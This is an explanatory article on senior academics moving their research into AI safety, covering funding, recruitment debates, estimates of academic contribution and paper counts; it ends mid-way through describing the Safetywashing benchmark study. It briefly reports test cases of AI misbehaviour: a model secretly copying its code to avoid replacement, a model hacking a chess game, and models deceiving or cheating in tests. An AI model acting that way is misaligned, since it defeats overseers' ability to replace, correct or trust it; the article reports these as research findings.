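# Established academics who redirect their research toward AI safety

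## What it means for an established academic to turn to AI safety

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that act against their makers' intentions. Many AI safety researchers are junior recruits, who entered the subject as students or soon after a degree. Others are senior entrants: professors of computer science, mathematics, economics or physics who already had a record in another subject or another part of AI. Redirecting means moving a substantial part of an existing research program to AI safety. Signing an open letter or adding a paragraph about safety to a paper on something else does not count. Funders, safety researchers and other academics disagree about whether anyone should encourage professors to redirect.

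### How a professor's research works

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for serious cause. In North America, a new professor usually works for about six years on probation, after which the department and the university decide whether to grant tenure, drawing on letters from outside experts in the same subject. Many other countries have similar permanent posts under other names. The usual justification for tenure is that it frees professors to take up an unpopular question, or fail at a hard one for five years, without losing their jobs.

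Tenure does not pay for the rest of what research needs. In most sciences a professor runs something like a small firm. Grants from a government agency, a foundation or a company pay for doctoral students, who stay for four to six years, and for postdocs, researchers with a recent doctorate on contracts of a year or more. They also pay for equipment and computing. The professor chooses the broad questions and the students and postdocs do much of the work. Other specialists review the resulting papers before a journal or conference accepts them, and a good run of papers helps the professor win the next grant and helps the students find jobs. The connected questions, methods, students and grants make up a research program, and a program has momentum: a professor who wants to leave it has to find new money and learn a new literature while the current students finish their theses. (A pure mathematician,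 who may need little beyond time and a few collaborators, can turn faster.)

Most of these parts appear in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin. He announced a large grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The grant would support a group of students and postdocs working for several years on theory motivated by AI alignment. He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates on the subject. He advertised for postdocs and told prospective doctoral students to name him in their applications. He had also applied for several grants to continue his quantum research, but was unsure whether the National Science Foundation, the main American public funder of such work, would be able to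 award them. His university job was secure either way, but what his group could work on depended on funding.

The people in such a group do not share the professor's protection. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) explains that it surveyed graduate students and postdocs because the personal stakes of AI in mathematics are highest for people at that stage. A professor who changes direction therefore takes some of the risk on behalf of group members, who will soon have to show their work to a hiring committee.

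### What AI safety research tries to solve

Dalrymple (2023) wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British government research funder ARIA, that no known technical solution would ensure that powerful AI systems interact as intended with the world and the people in it. Alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend, is hard because engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behavior line by line. They adjust an enormous quantity of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the system has learned or how it will act in a situation unlike its training.

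The worry now rests partly on test results. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of the methods behind current AI, cites two in *Introducing LawZero*. In one, a model that had learned it would be replaced secretly embedded its code in the system where its successor was to run. In the other, a model about to lose a game of chess hacked the computer to win. Neither did any damage. Bengio reads them as early warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, including extinction. Academics disagree about how far one can extrapolate from such tests to the fate of humanity.

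The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lists the main existing kinds of AI safety research to explain how its own work differs. Evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability examines the inside of the network to find what it has learned. Alignment training tries to instil the intended behavior, control tries to limit the harm from a system that lacks it, and safeguards protect models already in use. RESI's founders want to add formal foundations, meaning exact definitions of safety and mechanisms that provably meet them under stated assumptions, as in modern cryptography. This looks much closer to what a theorist already does than the other kinds do, which could be a good reason to choose it or a reason to be wary of it.

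AI safety research began outside universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded more than twenty years ago, when the community was very small, says it was the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a technical problem. It now says the problem is not on track to be solved in time. A professor who moves into AI safety therefore enters a field with its own history and funders, where people hold some firm opinions about what newcomers get wrong.

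### Degrees of redirecting

Signing a public warning is the smallest response to all this. It may influence governments, but it doesn't change the signatory's own research. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president to declare an AI "emergency", and another 500 mathematicians later endorsed their letter. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, describes the conference on mathematics in the age of AI that followed in October, which about 300 people attended at the society's headquarters and 700 more attended online.

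An academic can spend some working time on AI safety as a side project while continuing their main research. In 2025 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which describes several ways that people's use of AI, or AI that escapes their control, could kill all or almost all of humanity. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the paper came during a decade of growing concern, in which Tsimerman continued the mathematics that made his name.

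Moving the group's whole program is a much larger step. Bengio had spent years trying to give neural networks the capacity for deliberate reasoning. He says he took a "new scientific direction" in 2023, and he describes the organization he later founded as his team's response to the dangers he had come to see. Aaronson's move was partial, since he hoped to continue his quantum research alongside the new group. Partial moves may well be more common, because a professor with six students at different stages can seldom redirect all of their work at once.

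Some professors instead take leave, and the university holds their post open while they work elsewhere. Tsimerman took leave in the summer of 2026 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*.

Some academics go as far as founding a new organization. Bengio's LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). RESI is a more recent example. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are eminent cryptographers, and the third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety staff to start it.

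These are degrees of involvement, and one person can move between them. Tsimerman went from a side project to a company to his own institute, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, in little more than a year. The institute also plans an intermediate option, a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area where up to 30 mathematics faculty can try the subject and still return home afterward.

Publicly warning about AI does not reliably or quickly lead academics to change their research. Bengio first spoke out in March 2023. By late August, when TIME interviewed him, he had testified before the US Senate and written on AI policy, but the magazine still described technical safety research as something he intended to begin. Counting signatures on warnings would greatly overestimate how many academics have redirected their research.

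Academics can move into AI, or protest about it, without turning to AI safety. Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, took leave from the University of Virginia to join Axiom Math, a startup founded by his former student. Linh (2026), in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*, calls this a rare career shift for a senior academic, but the company's business is AI for mathematics. In 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Pachter (2026) explains in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the misalignment is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, who want understanding rather than a rush of announced solutions. Someone could share this complaint about how companies treat a profession and still think catastrophic risk absurd.

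### A short chronology

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, awarded grants for AI safety research. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, on leave from the University of Texas. ChatGPT came out that November, and in March 2023 Bengio began to speak publicly about the risks of AI. Within weeks Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio, left Google to warn about them too. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and announced at the medallists' press conference on July 23 that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The Harvard Society of Fellows, where he had been a junior fellow, reported the medal and his change of focus in one notice.

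### Why famous cases mislead

That list includes only eminent scientists who moved to AI safety, so it doesn't show what usually happens when such scientists think hard about AI. A professor who considers the question for a month, decides against moving and goes back to work makes no public announcement, and so doesn't appear on the list.

Bengio's history shows how an academic's decision not to turn to AI safety can go unnoticed. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication. He understood its argument about misaligned AI but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away to him, and he thought society would gain large benefits long before then. It would also probably be quite unlike current methods, so designing safety mechanisms for it seemed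 premature. He was glad that some people studied safety and content not to be one of them. These were considered reasons, and he says they were still common among AI researchers when he wrote. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. If he hadn't changed his mind, nobody outside his circle would know that one of the most important people in AI had considered the case for redirecting his research in 2019 and decided against it.

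Academics who do move into AI safety also have a motive to speak publicly about it. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in Understanding AI, quotes Tsimerman as saying the day after his announcement, "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can." He explained that he had some publicity to use. By the end of November he was making the argument to general readers in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026). Yu Deng of the University of Chicago won the same medal at the same congress, but his view that AI will help mathematicians and not replace them is on record largely because a high school reporter asked the whole panel a question. The Understanding AI reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians there and found that many held views close to Deng's and expected to carry on with better tools. They were discussing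 the future of their profession, not whether to work on safety, so they can't be counted as having decided against it. Opinion may also have shifted since, as the Royal Society letter came two months later and its signatories pointed to how far the leading models had advanced in only three months. Still, the interviews give some idea of how many academics continue their work with little publicity for each one who changes direction.

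Looking only at famous cases can mislead us about why academics move to AI safety, as well as about how many do. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 professors consider the change, 20 make it, and 15 of those 20 had been offered a large grant. If 735 of the 980 who stayed had a similar offer, the proportion would be three in four in both groups, and the grants would not explain who moved. The famous cases include only people who moved, so they can't provide this comparison. The question of money arises because Open Philanthropy, under its old name or its new one, helped fund Aaronson's group, LawZero and Tsimerman's institute.

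The bias probably makes the move look easier than it is. A Fields medallist or a Turing Award winner can get through a few unproductive years, and a less celebrated professor who tried the subject, published little and returned to their old field would go as unnoticed as one who never tried. The bias could also make such moves look rarer than they are, since many professors may have shifted two students and a grant to AI safety without any press coverage. Large studies of ordinary scientific careers are a better guide to both questions than any set of profiles, though few of them concern AI safety.

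There are three broad views on whether to encourage established academics to move into AI safety. Some think the field lacks people who can solve hard problems, run groups and command respect, so persuading established researchers to redirect is among the best uses of money and effort. Others accept the danger but expect the recruits to streetlight, choosing problems that their known methods can handle over those that matter most, or to relabel what they were already doing. A third group thinks professors should not turn toward catastrophic risk, because the case for it is weak or because it draws talent away from better-founded work. The disagreement is largely about matters of fact: whether tenure makes people willing to move, what they give up by moving, whether grants change the research or only its description, and whether old methods work on the new problems. It also depends on how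 students and colleagues respond, and on whether a university is the right place for the work.

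## The case for recruiting established researchers

The case usually begins with how few people work on AI safety. For his essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the doctoral student Gavin Leech (2020) counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. As far as he knew, only 37 of them worked on alignment full-time. By 2025, organizations dedicated to technical AI safety had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, still fewer than the faculty of one large university.

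Leech thought the field was especially short of people who could guide and train beginners, which professors do for a living. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied under the essay that senior academics wouldn't necessarily have anything useful to say about the subject. His impression was that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers without good ideas about long-term alignment. Both could be right, because much of supervision is general, such as noticing that a question is too big or that an experiment doesn't show what the student thinks it shows. That help is worth having even from a professor who can't judge which safety problems matter, as long as someone else in the group can.

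Supporters also hope that professors will bring methods that the field lacks. RESI's founders point to the history of their own subject, cryptography. Early designers of ciphers patched them each time someone broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined exactly what "secure" should mean and invented schemes that met the definition. Some of those schemes have withstood decades of attack. The founders argue that testing an AI system can reveal failures but can't establish that an important kind of failure is absent. Dalrymple made a similar bet on combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world in which an AI system acts. Tsimerman, quoted by Be Giant, says his colleagues suit such work because nobody yet has the right ideas for safe superintelligence, and working without knowing the answers is "where mathematicians are extremely comfortable."

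A commenter on Leech's essay objected that a proof shows that a program meets a specification, and nobody can write the specification for "recognizes kittens", let alone for "doesn't manipulate us". RESI's founders would presumably answer that writing such definitions is the job. Both sides agree that the definitions are missing, but disagree about whether people who found them for encryption are likely to find them for AI safety.

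Academics' standing is another reason to recruit them. Leech pointed out that an ordinary academic can influence policy, teach hundreds of students and affect how a whole discipline regards alignment, including alignment work done outside universities. Academics can also apply for government-scale research funding. He left all these advantages out of his estimate of the academic contribution, so he thought the estimate was conservative.

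### Concrete problems and peer review

Some supporters think universities would improve the research itself. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that publishing a paper forces a researcher to state a definite problem and show progress on it, and that reviews provide feedback a blog post may never get. It admits that academia is slow and bureaucratic and that its peer review is often poor, but adds that most people rely on academia to tell science from quackery. The essay suggests that excellent researchers who already consider the problem important may stay away because it is vague, so the safety community should focus on defining subproblems. One commenter compared this to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common target, and said safety researchers should set the contest and let academics win it.

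Another commenter, Steven, objected that nobody had chosen to leave the problems vague. Researchers were still looking for the right way to frame them and couldn't produce one at will. As a counterexample, he said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation inside a neural network, had been well defined for at least two years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter who had suggested the contest answered that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. A comment on Leech's essay weakens that reply. The commenter, who worked on medical AI, believed that over 90% of explainability research did very little to show how models work, because it aimed mostly at making users trust them.

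The complaint that academia is too slow is harder to answer. One critic thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needed it in 10, and that the pressure to publish favors whatever a group can finish soon with existing systems. Some eminent entrants seem to share the worry. Tsimerman's institute will hold seminars and working groups like a mathematics department, but it will bypass peer review when speed requires, and publish through lecture notes and blogs. RESI's founders want a culture that values sharing over being first to publish, though they promise to protect the credit and careers of junior researchers. The argument that professors can make problems concrete has held up better than the argument that they will bring peer review.

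### The proposals to pay Terence Tao

If the field needs people of proven ability, a donor could try to pay them to join. People in online AI safety forums have argued for years about whether to offer very large sums to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and others like him to work on AI safety.

Greg Colbourn developed the most detailed version between November 2021 and November 2022. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed a prestigious fellowship paying perhaps $5 million for a year's work on alignment. It would be open to Fields medallists, or to anyone whom a panel of leading safety researchers would pick for a dream team. Fellows might start with a two-week retreat and continue if it went well. Unlike a prize, the money wouldn't depend on results. Colbourn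 answered the objection that such people don't care about money by suggesting that they might care about what it could do for their subject, such as endowing scholarships or an institute. The fund could also compensate employers. For example, he imagined $10 million for Terence Tao and $5 million for UCLA, where Tao works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that money would persuade established researchers to work on AI safety. A forum user who signed as P. quoted him in 2022 as saying that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But all the advisers Yudkowsky had asked said that you can't pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that he and his colleagues had already "extensively verified" that offering money didn't particularly work with university professors.

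His other doubt, which Colbourn quotes at length, was whether the work would be any good. Famous geniuses have mostly proved themselves in fields with quick feedback on whether a result is right, and they may not do as well without it. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were or be able to tell good alignment work from bad, and neither would the people funding them. Colbourn replied that this might be true but someone should test it, and he offered to contribute a significant fraction of his own wealth.

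P. replied to the first doubt that hardly anyone had asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had spoken of wanting Tao on a future safety team, but by his own account hadn't quite told Tao the full plan. P. knew of no real attempt to recruit Tao or anyone comparable, so P. posted a draft email to him and gave readers until June 23 to explain why it shouldn't be sent. Among the many objections, one reader found the email pushy, since Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgment of what was urgent. Another, who had a mathematics background, said that cranks already told Tao in his blog comments that he was wasting his time, and that he would probably ignore the email as more of the same. P. turned to other targets after hearing that someone better placed would soon contact Tao.

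Mathematicians sometimes change employers, probably partly for money. Abhinav Kumar, who co-wrote a celebrated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei hired four Fields medallists, although Colbourn notes that they stayed close to their earlier research. These cases are slight evidence against the claim that money can't sway these people. They don't address the doubt about quality, because a hedge fund learns fairly quickly whether a trading idea loses money.

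Aaronson's case is closer. He had written on his blog that he would work on alignment only if a technical problem gripped him. Commenters then asked what it would take, and according to one of P.'s readers, he provisionally named $500,000 for a year's leave, a tenth of Colbourn's figure. He accepted an offer from Jan Leike of OpenAI. This suggests that a serious request can matter more than an enormous sum, at least for someone who has known about the problem for years.

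Nobody tested the full proposal. Colbourn was about to publish it in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, eliminating a large source of money for such projects. He privately approached people and organizations but found none willing to run the fellowship. By the time he published the proposal in March 2023, he thought a global moratorium on building human-level AI was more urgent.

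In 2026 a Fields medallist did move, with no sign of a multimillion-dollar fellowship. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he moved because he considers the problem important. The coverage doesn't make clear whether he or OpenAI made the first approach, so the move may not have been unprompted, but his interest clearly came before the job. That fits what Yudkowsky's advisers told him. The move also suggests that a mathematician's interests can change. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes a man who loves solving hard problems first and now fears for mathematics as a field. If AI takes away the chance to be first, a top mathematician gives up less by leaving, and offers that would have failed in 2022 might succeed now. The doubt about quality remains, and the machine learning professor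 Luca Ambrogioni joked that hiring Tsimerman for safety was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager."

Tsimerman's own institute is a cheaper and less exclusive version of the fellowship. According to Hemmadi, it has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Spending all of that on a single semester for 30 faculty would come to about $330,000 each. The institute can take people who already want to try, so it doesn't have to overcome a lack of interest. There may be many such people. When the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran its *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in late 2025, it said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear way to do so. The visitors will also learn from researchers who build the most advanced models, which should help them find the real difficulties. The first full semester begins in January 2027.

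### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Academics might contribute to AI safety without redirecting their research, if enough of their ordinary work is useful. Leech tried to estimate how much they already contributed. He compared them with "EA safety", his term for the dedicated organizations and independent researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

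He began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find what share of their work was relevant, he used four fractions. *C* is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and *S* is the share devoted to making existing systems safe. *CS* is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with this short-term safety work. *SL* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling far more advanced AI. The relevant share is then

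SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives a headcount. Leech then cut this by 80%, assuming that adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. He left out industry, other disciplines and the best-known academic safety centers. He concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as the dedicated groups, though he had little confidence in the particular numbers and called his interval vast.

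If, to use made-up figures, C is 80%, CS and S are each 5%, and SL is 10%, then SR is 0.9%. For 90,000 academics, that means 810 people, or 162 after the discount, which is more than the 94 who had posted on the Alignment Forum. But SL appears in both terms, so the result is proportional to it. If SL is 1%, the 162 people become 16. If long-term safety is a different kind of problem, a possibility Leech raised himself, the result is close to zero.

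Most of the objections concerned the discount. Shlegeris thought alignment required focused attention, and that people pursuing other goals would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount of about 95% given the figures above. He also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from roughly two decades, then remarked that two from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only those he happened to know. Another commenter said nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because so many academics study animals. A third worried that mainstream AI research speeds up capabilities at least as much as it helps safety.

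A commenter who signed as Vojta didn't know whether working on a relevant topic without the danger in mind reduces the work's value by 10% or by 98%, but argued that if the loss is large, there is a lot to gain by getting academics to aim at the problem. With Leech's 80% discount, a professor who redirects becomes five times as useful, and with a 98% discount, fifty times. This assumes that the professor's deliberate safety work would be as good as that of people already in the field. Anyone who expects professors to choose problems that are easy to study over those that matter most will reject that assumption.

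The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 Leech had to guess whether work on current systems would help with dangerous ones. Since then researchers have seen current models deceive and cheat in tests, which makes a very low value for SL harder to defend. He also forecast that academic safety research would grow and might eventually dwarf the rest of the field. In 2023 a doctoral student in Amsterdam made a similar forecast in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. One reader expected most of the new work to be near-term and flawed, and perhaps 0.05% of it to be critical.

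### Counting the papers

The broadest count of AI safety research is by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Output grew 312% over that period, but the articles made up only about 2% of AI research. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

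ETO's newer figures cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organizations contributed to 11,829 articles, 21% of the total, and authors at Chinese organizations to 6,772, though Chinese output was growing much faster. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Only two of the ten largest producers are companies, but their articles average more citations than those of any university on the list.

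These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real conditions. It labeled sample articles by that definition and built an automatic classifier from the labels. Papers on bias in credit scoring or on cars that misread damaged road signs can qualify. Research agendas don't qualify, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to, although new definitions are much of what supporters want from senior theorists. The totals are also rough. In the earlier analysis, the American share was 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, which is more than the newer figure even though the newer one covers a later and busier period. A change in the data or the classifier seems a likelier explanation than a fall in American research.

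A tracker released in 2026 uses a narrower definition and covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by title and abstract, separating AI safety from neighboring topics such as fairness and general reliability. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, even though NeurIPS 2026 had yet to take place.

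The makers then searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for known safety organizations, training programs and funders. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. Between 2019 and 2026, safety papers with a connection to any of these groups grew from 5 to 150, while those without one grew from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures cover only papers whose text the makers could retrieve. The makers call their count of connections a lower bound, because the search used a fixed list of names and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Still, it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from outside the dedicated organizations.

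This is what Leech expected, and it is good news for anyone who wants academics involved, but it doesn't show that professors redirected their research. The 804 papers could come from senior entrants, from doctoral students who chose the topic themselves, or from groups that relabelled their existing work. A classifier that sees only a title and abstract would have particular trouble detecting relabelling, since authors write both.

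Acceptance at these conferences means that reviewers preferred a paper to the 70% or more they rejected, which is some evidence of competence, and citations show that other researchers noticed it. But a paper can do well on both measures and make no difference to whether advanced AI is safe, and an important result may appear only as a blog post. The tracker does show where the effort goes, with 657 papers on interpretability and 9 on control, though control researchers may simply publish elsewhere. Another of Leech's commenters pointed out that some parts of safety can't substitute for others. If the world needs both interpretability and control, more interpretability papers won't make up for a shortage of work on control. The tracker's makers concluded that the field should now try to make interested researchers' work more relevant and varied, and not only increase their number.

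## The case that established researchers will choose the wrong problems

Some people who deeply fear an AI catastrophe expect little from recruiting professors. They predict that the newcomers will "streetlight", meaning they will work on problems that known methods can handle rather than the ones that matter most. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

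John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, retold the joke at the start of *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) and wrote that it described most of the field. He didn't try to prove this, and referred doubters to earlier essays. He wanted to explain how a field full of clever, worried people could end up searching in the wrong place.

### How a field drifts toward easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. Suppose two new researchers, Alice and Bob, have ordinary computer science degrees and a few months' funding. Alice studies how to make an AI system report what it really knows when nobody can check its answers. She comes to see why this is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and his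 funders keep paying him, though hardly anyone can tell whether those results affect humanity's survival. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems.

Wentworth points out that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones. The model shows how streetlighting could arise, not whether it has. A grant panel that renews whatever produced results last time would select professors in the same way as beginners.

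His second explanation, "flinching away", concerns an individual researcher's thinking. Carol takes up Alice's problem and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to observe it. People would then be unable to see its failures and learn from them by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier. She justifies the choice afterward, for example by saying that the easier version is useful marginal progress or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks arguing with these reasons is futile because Carol will find others.

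That makes the flinching model hard to test. A critic who later reviewed Wentworth's essay called it "armchair psychologizing" and thought that much of what he condemns is a sensible choice to put solvable problems first. The theorists' disagreement about which problems matter strengthens this reply, because someone who spends ten years on a hard problem that turns out not to matter has wasted as much time as Bob. The theorists have published different lists of the hard problems, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, answered Yudkowsky's list with 27 disagreements.

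Bob can also take some encouragement from the history of AI. For years many language researchers dismissed neural networks as a shallow trick that didn't address real understanding, and some of the early papers on scaling them up attracted little academic interest. Yet this work led to progress on the problem it had seemed to avoid. When a critic made this comparison, Wentworth answered that most current alignment work wouldn't survive the changes that more advanced AI will bring. But he made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times longer than it seems to have. Interpretability makes up a large share of the safety papers in the conference tracker, so his complaint applies less to academic safety research than his essay suggests.

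### The physics postdoc standard

Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which he says had supplied the field with typical science undergraduates from typical universities, who lacked the skill to see a way to start on the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the credential, as he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, doesn't provide comparable general skill. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study.

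Wentworth seems to be wrong about some of the facts. Only about a fifth of recent participants in MATS, a large training program for alignment researchers, were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Still, if he is right about the skill, his argument favors some experienced outsiders, because a 45-year-old physicist has far more of this background than a 21-year-old student. He would presumably welcome the physicist but be less enthusiastic about a professor of machine learning.

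He would also keep the physicists mostly apart from the existing field, so that they reward one another for progress on hard problems. Tsimerman's institute instead plans to have its visitors learn from people who build the leading models.

Wentworth says he values physicists mainly for the amount of applied mathematics they know, because people usually find a foothold when a problem resembles something familiar and they can borrow its tools. But researchers also streetlight by starting with familiar tools and choosing problems that fit them. A good entrant starts with the hard problem and then looks for a tool. Someone reading the finished paper may be unable to tell which came first, and the author may not be sure either.

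### Yudkowsky on proven talent

Yudkowsky's doubt about hiring people like Terence Tao is part of a longer argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that geniuses whose achievements are easy to recognize not only rely on quick feedback but also chose fields where their ability would show, which may not be where humanity most needed it. He also thinks they probably lack whatever alignment requires, because it is rare.

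Mathematicians get unusually good feedback because other people can check their proofs. In alignment, a method could work on every system weak enough to test safely and still fail on the first dangerously powerful one. Researchers in a young field normally learn from the failures of its optimists, but Yudkowsky argues that the field of alignment may not survive its first major failure.

By the rare ability, Yudkowsky means noticing lethal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out. He doubts that people who waited for a persuasive argument will do real alignment work, and admits that he doesn't know how to teach the ability. Bengio would fail this test, because he read Russell's argument in 2019, understood it and carried on as before. But the test may be a bad one, because seeing a danger early and solving a technical problem once you have seen it are different abilities, and Yudkowsky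 gives little evidence that people who have one also have the other.

His argument about feedback applies equally to students, independent researchers and MIRI's own staff. They get no better feedback on alignment than a Fields medallist would, and most of them haven't done great work in any other field. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than a random person. He also imagines that in a world that was handling the problem well, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he has some hope for physicists, mostly those at the start of their careers.

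Yudkowsky sees a little more hope in separating a credible promise of large rewards for anyone who has produced good work from advance payments to people who might produce it later. Colbourn's fellowship offered only advance payments. But rewarding good work requires judges who can recognize it, and Yudkowsky says the field can't recognize it. The May 2025 revision of *AGI Ruin* omits the passage on geniuses, but it shortens that whole part of the essay, so the omission isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

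### What researchers can publish

In the revised essay, Yudkowsky also keeps his complaint that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He asks why anyone who can get funding that way would take on something harder and probably fail.

A doctoral student has to produce enough papers to get a job by the end of the degree. Reviewers in machine learning usually want experiments, and researchers can't run experiments on a danger that will appear only in much more capable systems that don't exist yet. A question that takes four years may also yield one paper or none. A university group therefore looks for a piece of the problem that it can test on current models before the next conference deadline. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* wrote that a watered-down problem can do harm if it persuades people that alignment is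 easier than it is.

The essay accepted that researchers would distort their work somewhat to suit the measure, but argued that this was better than being unable to measure progress at all. On this view, papers supply the quick feedback that Yudkowsky says alignment lacks. This only partly answers him, because a good reviewer can find a mistake in an experiment, but most reviewers can't easily judge whether the experiment is relevant to systems that don't exist yet.

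A better reply is that people outside universities have bad incentives too, so professors might at least bring different biases. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and researchers avoiding projects they expected to be refused. Independent researchers often live on grants of about six months, which is shorter than most academic deadlines. Nonprofits can move faster than either, but Transformer reports that their staff and funders belong to a small social circle whose research concentrates on a few ideas. Natural language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic work.

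Funders can reduce the risk by paying for a particular project. Steven, the commenter who had defended work outside universities, predicted that a university given money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to their CVs. A funder can judge a specific proposal from a named professor on its merits.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

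*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best numerical evidence on relabelling. It examines whether benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure safety or just general ability. If a safety benchmark mostly measures ability, a developer can raise the score by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score, using twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found PC₁, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. The score of model *i* is

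Capability score of *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Among 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. Ren and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The researchers also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by training computation, where they could estimate it. They flipped safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

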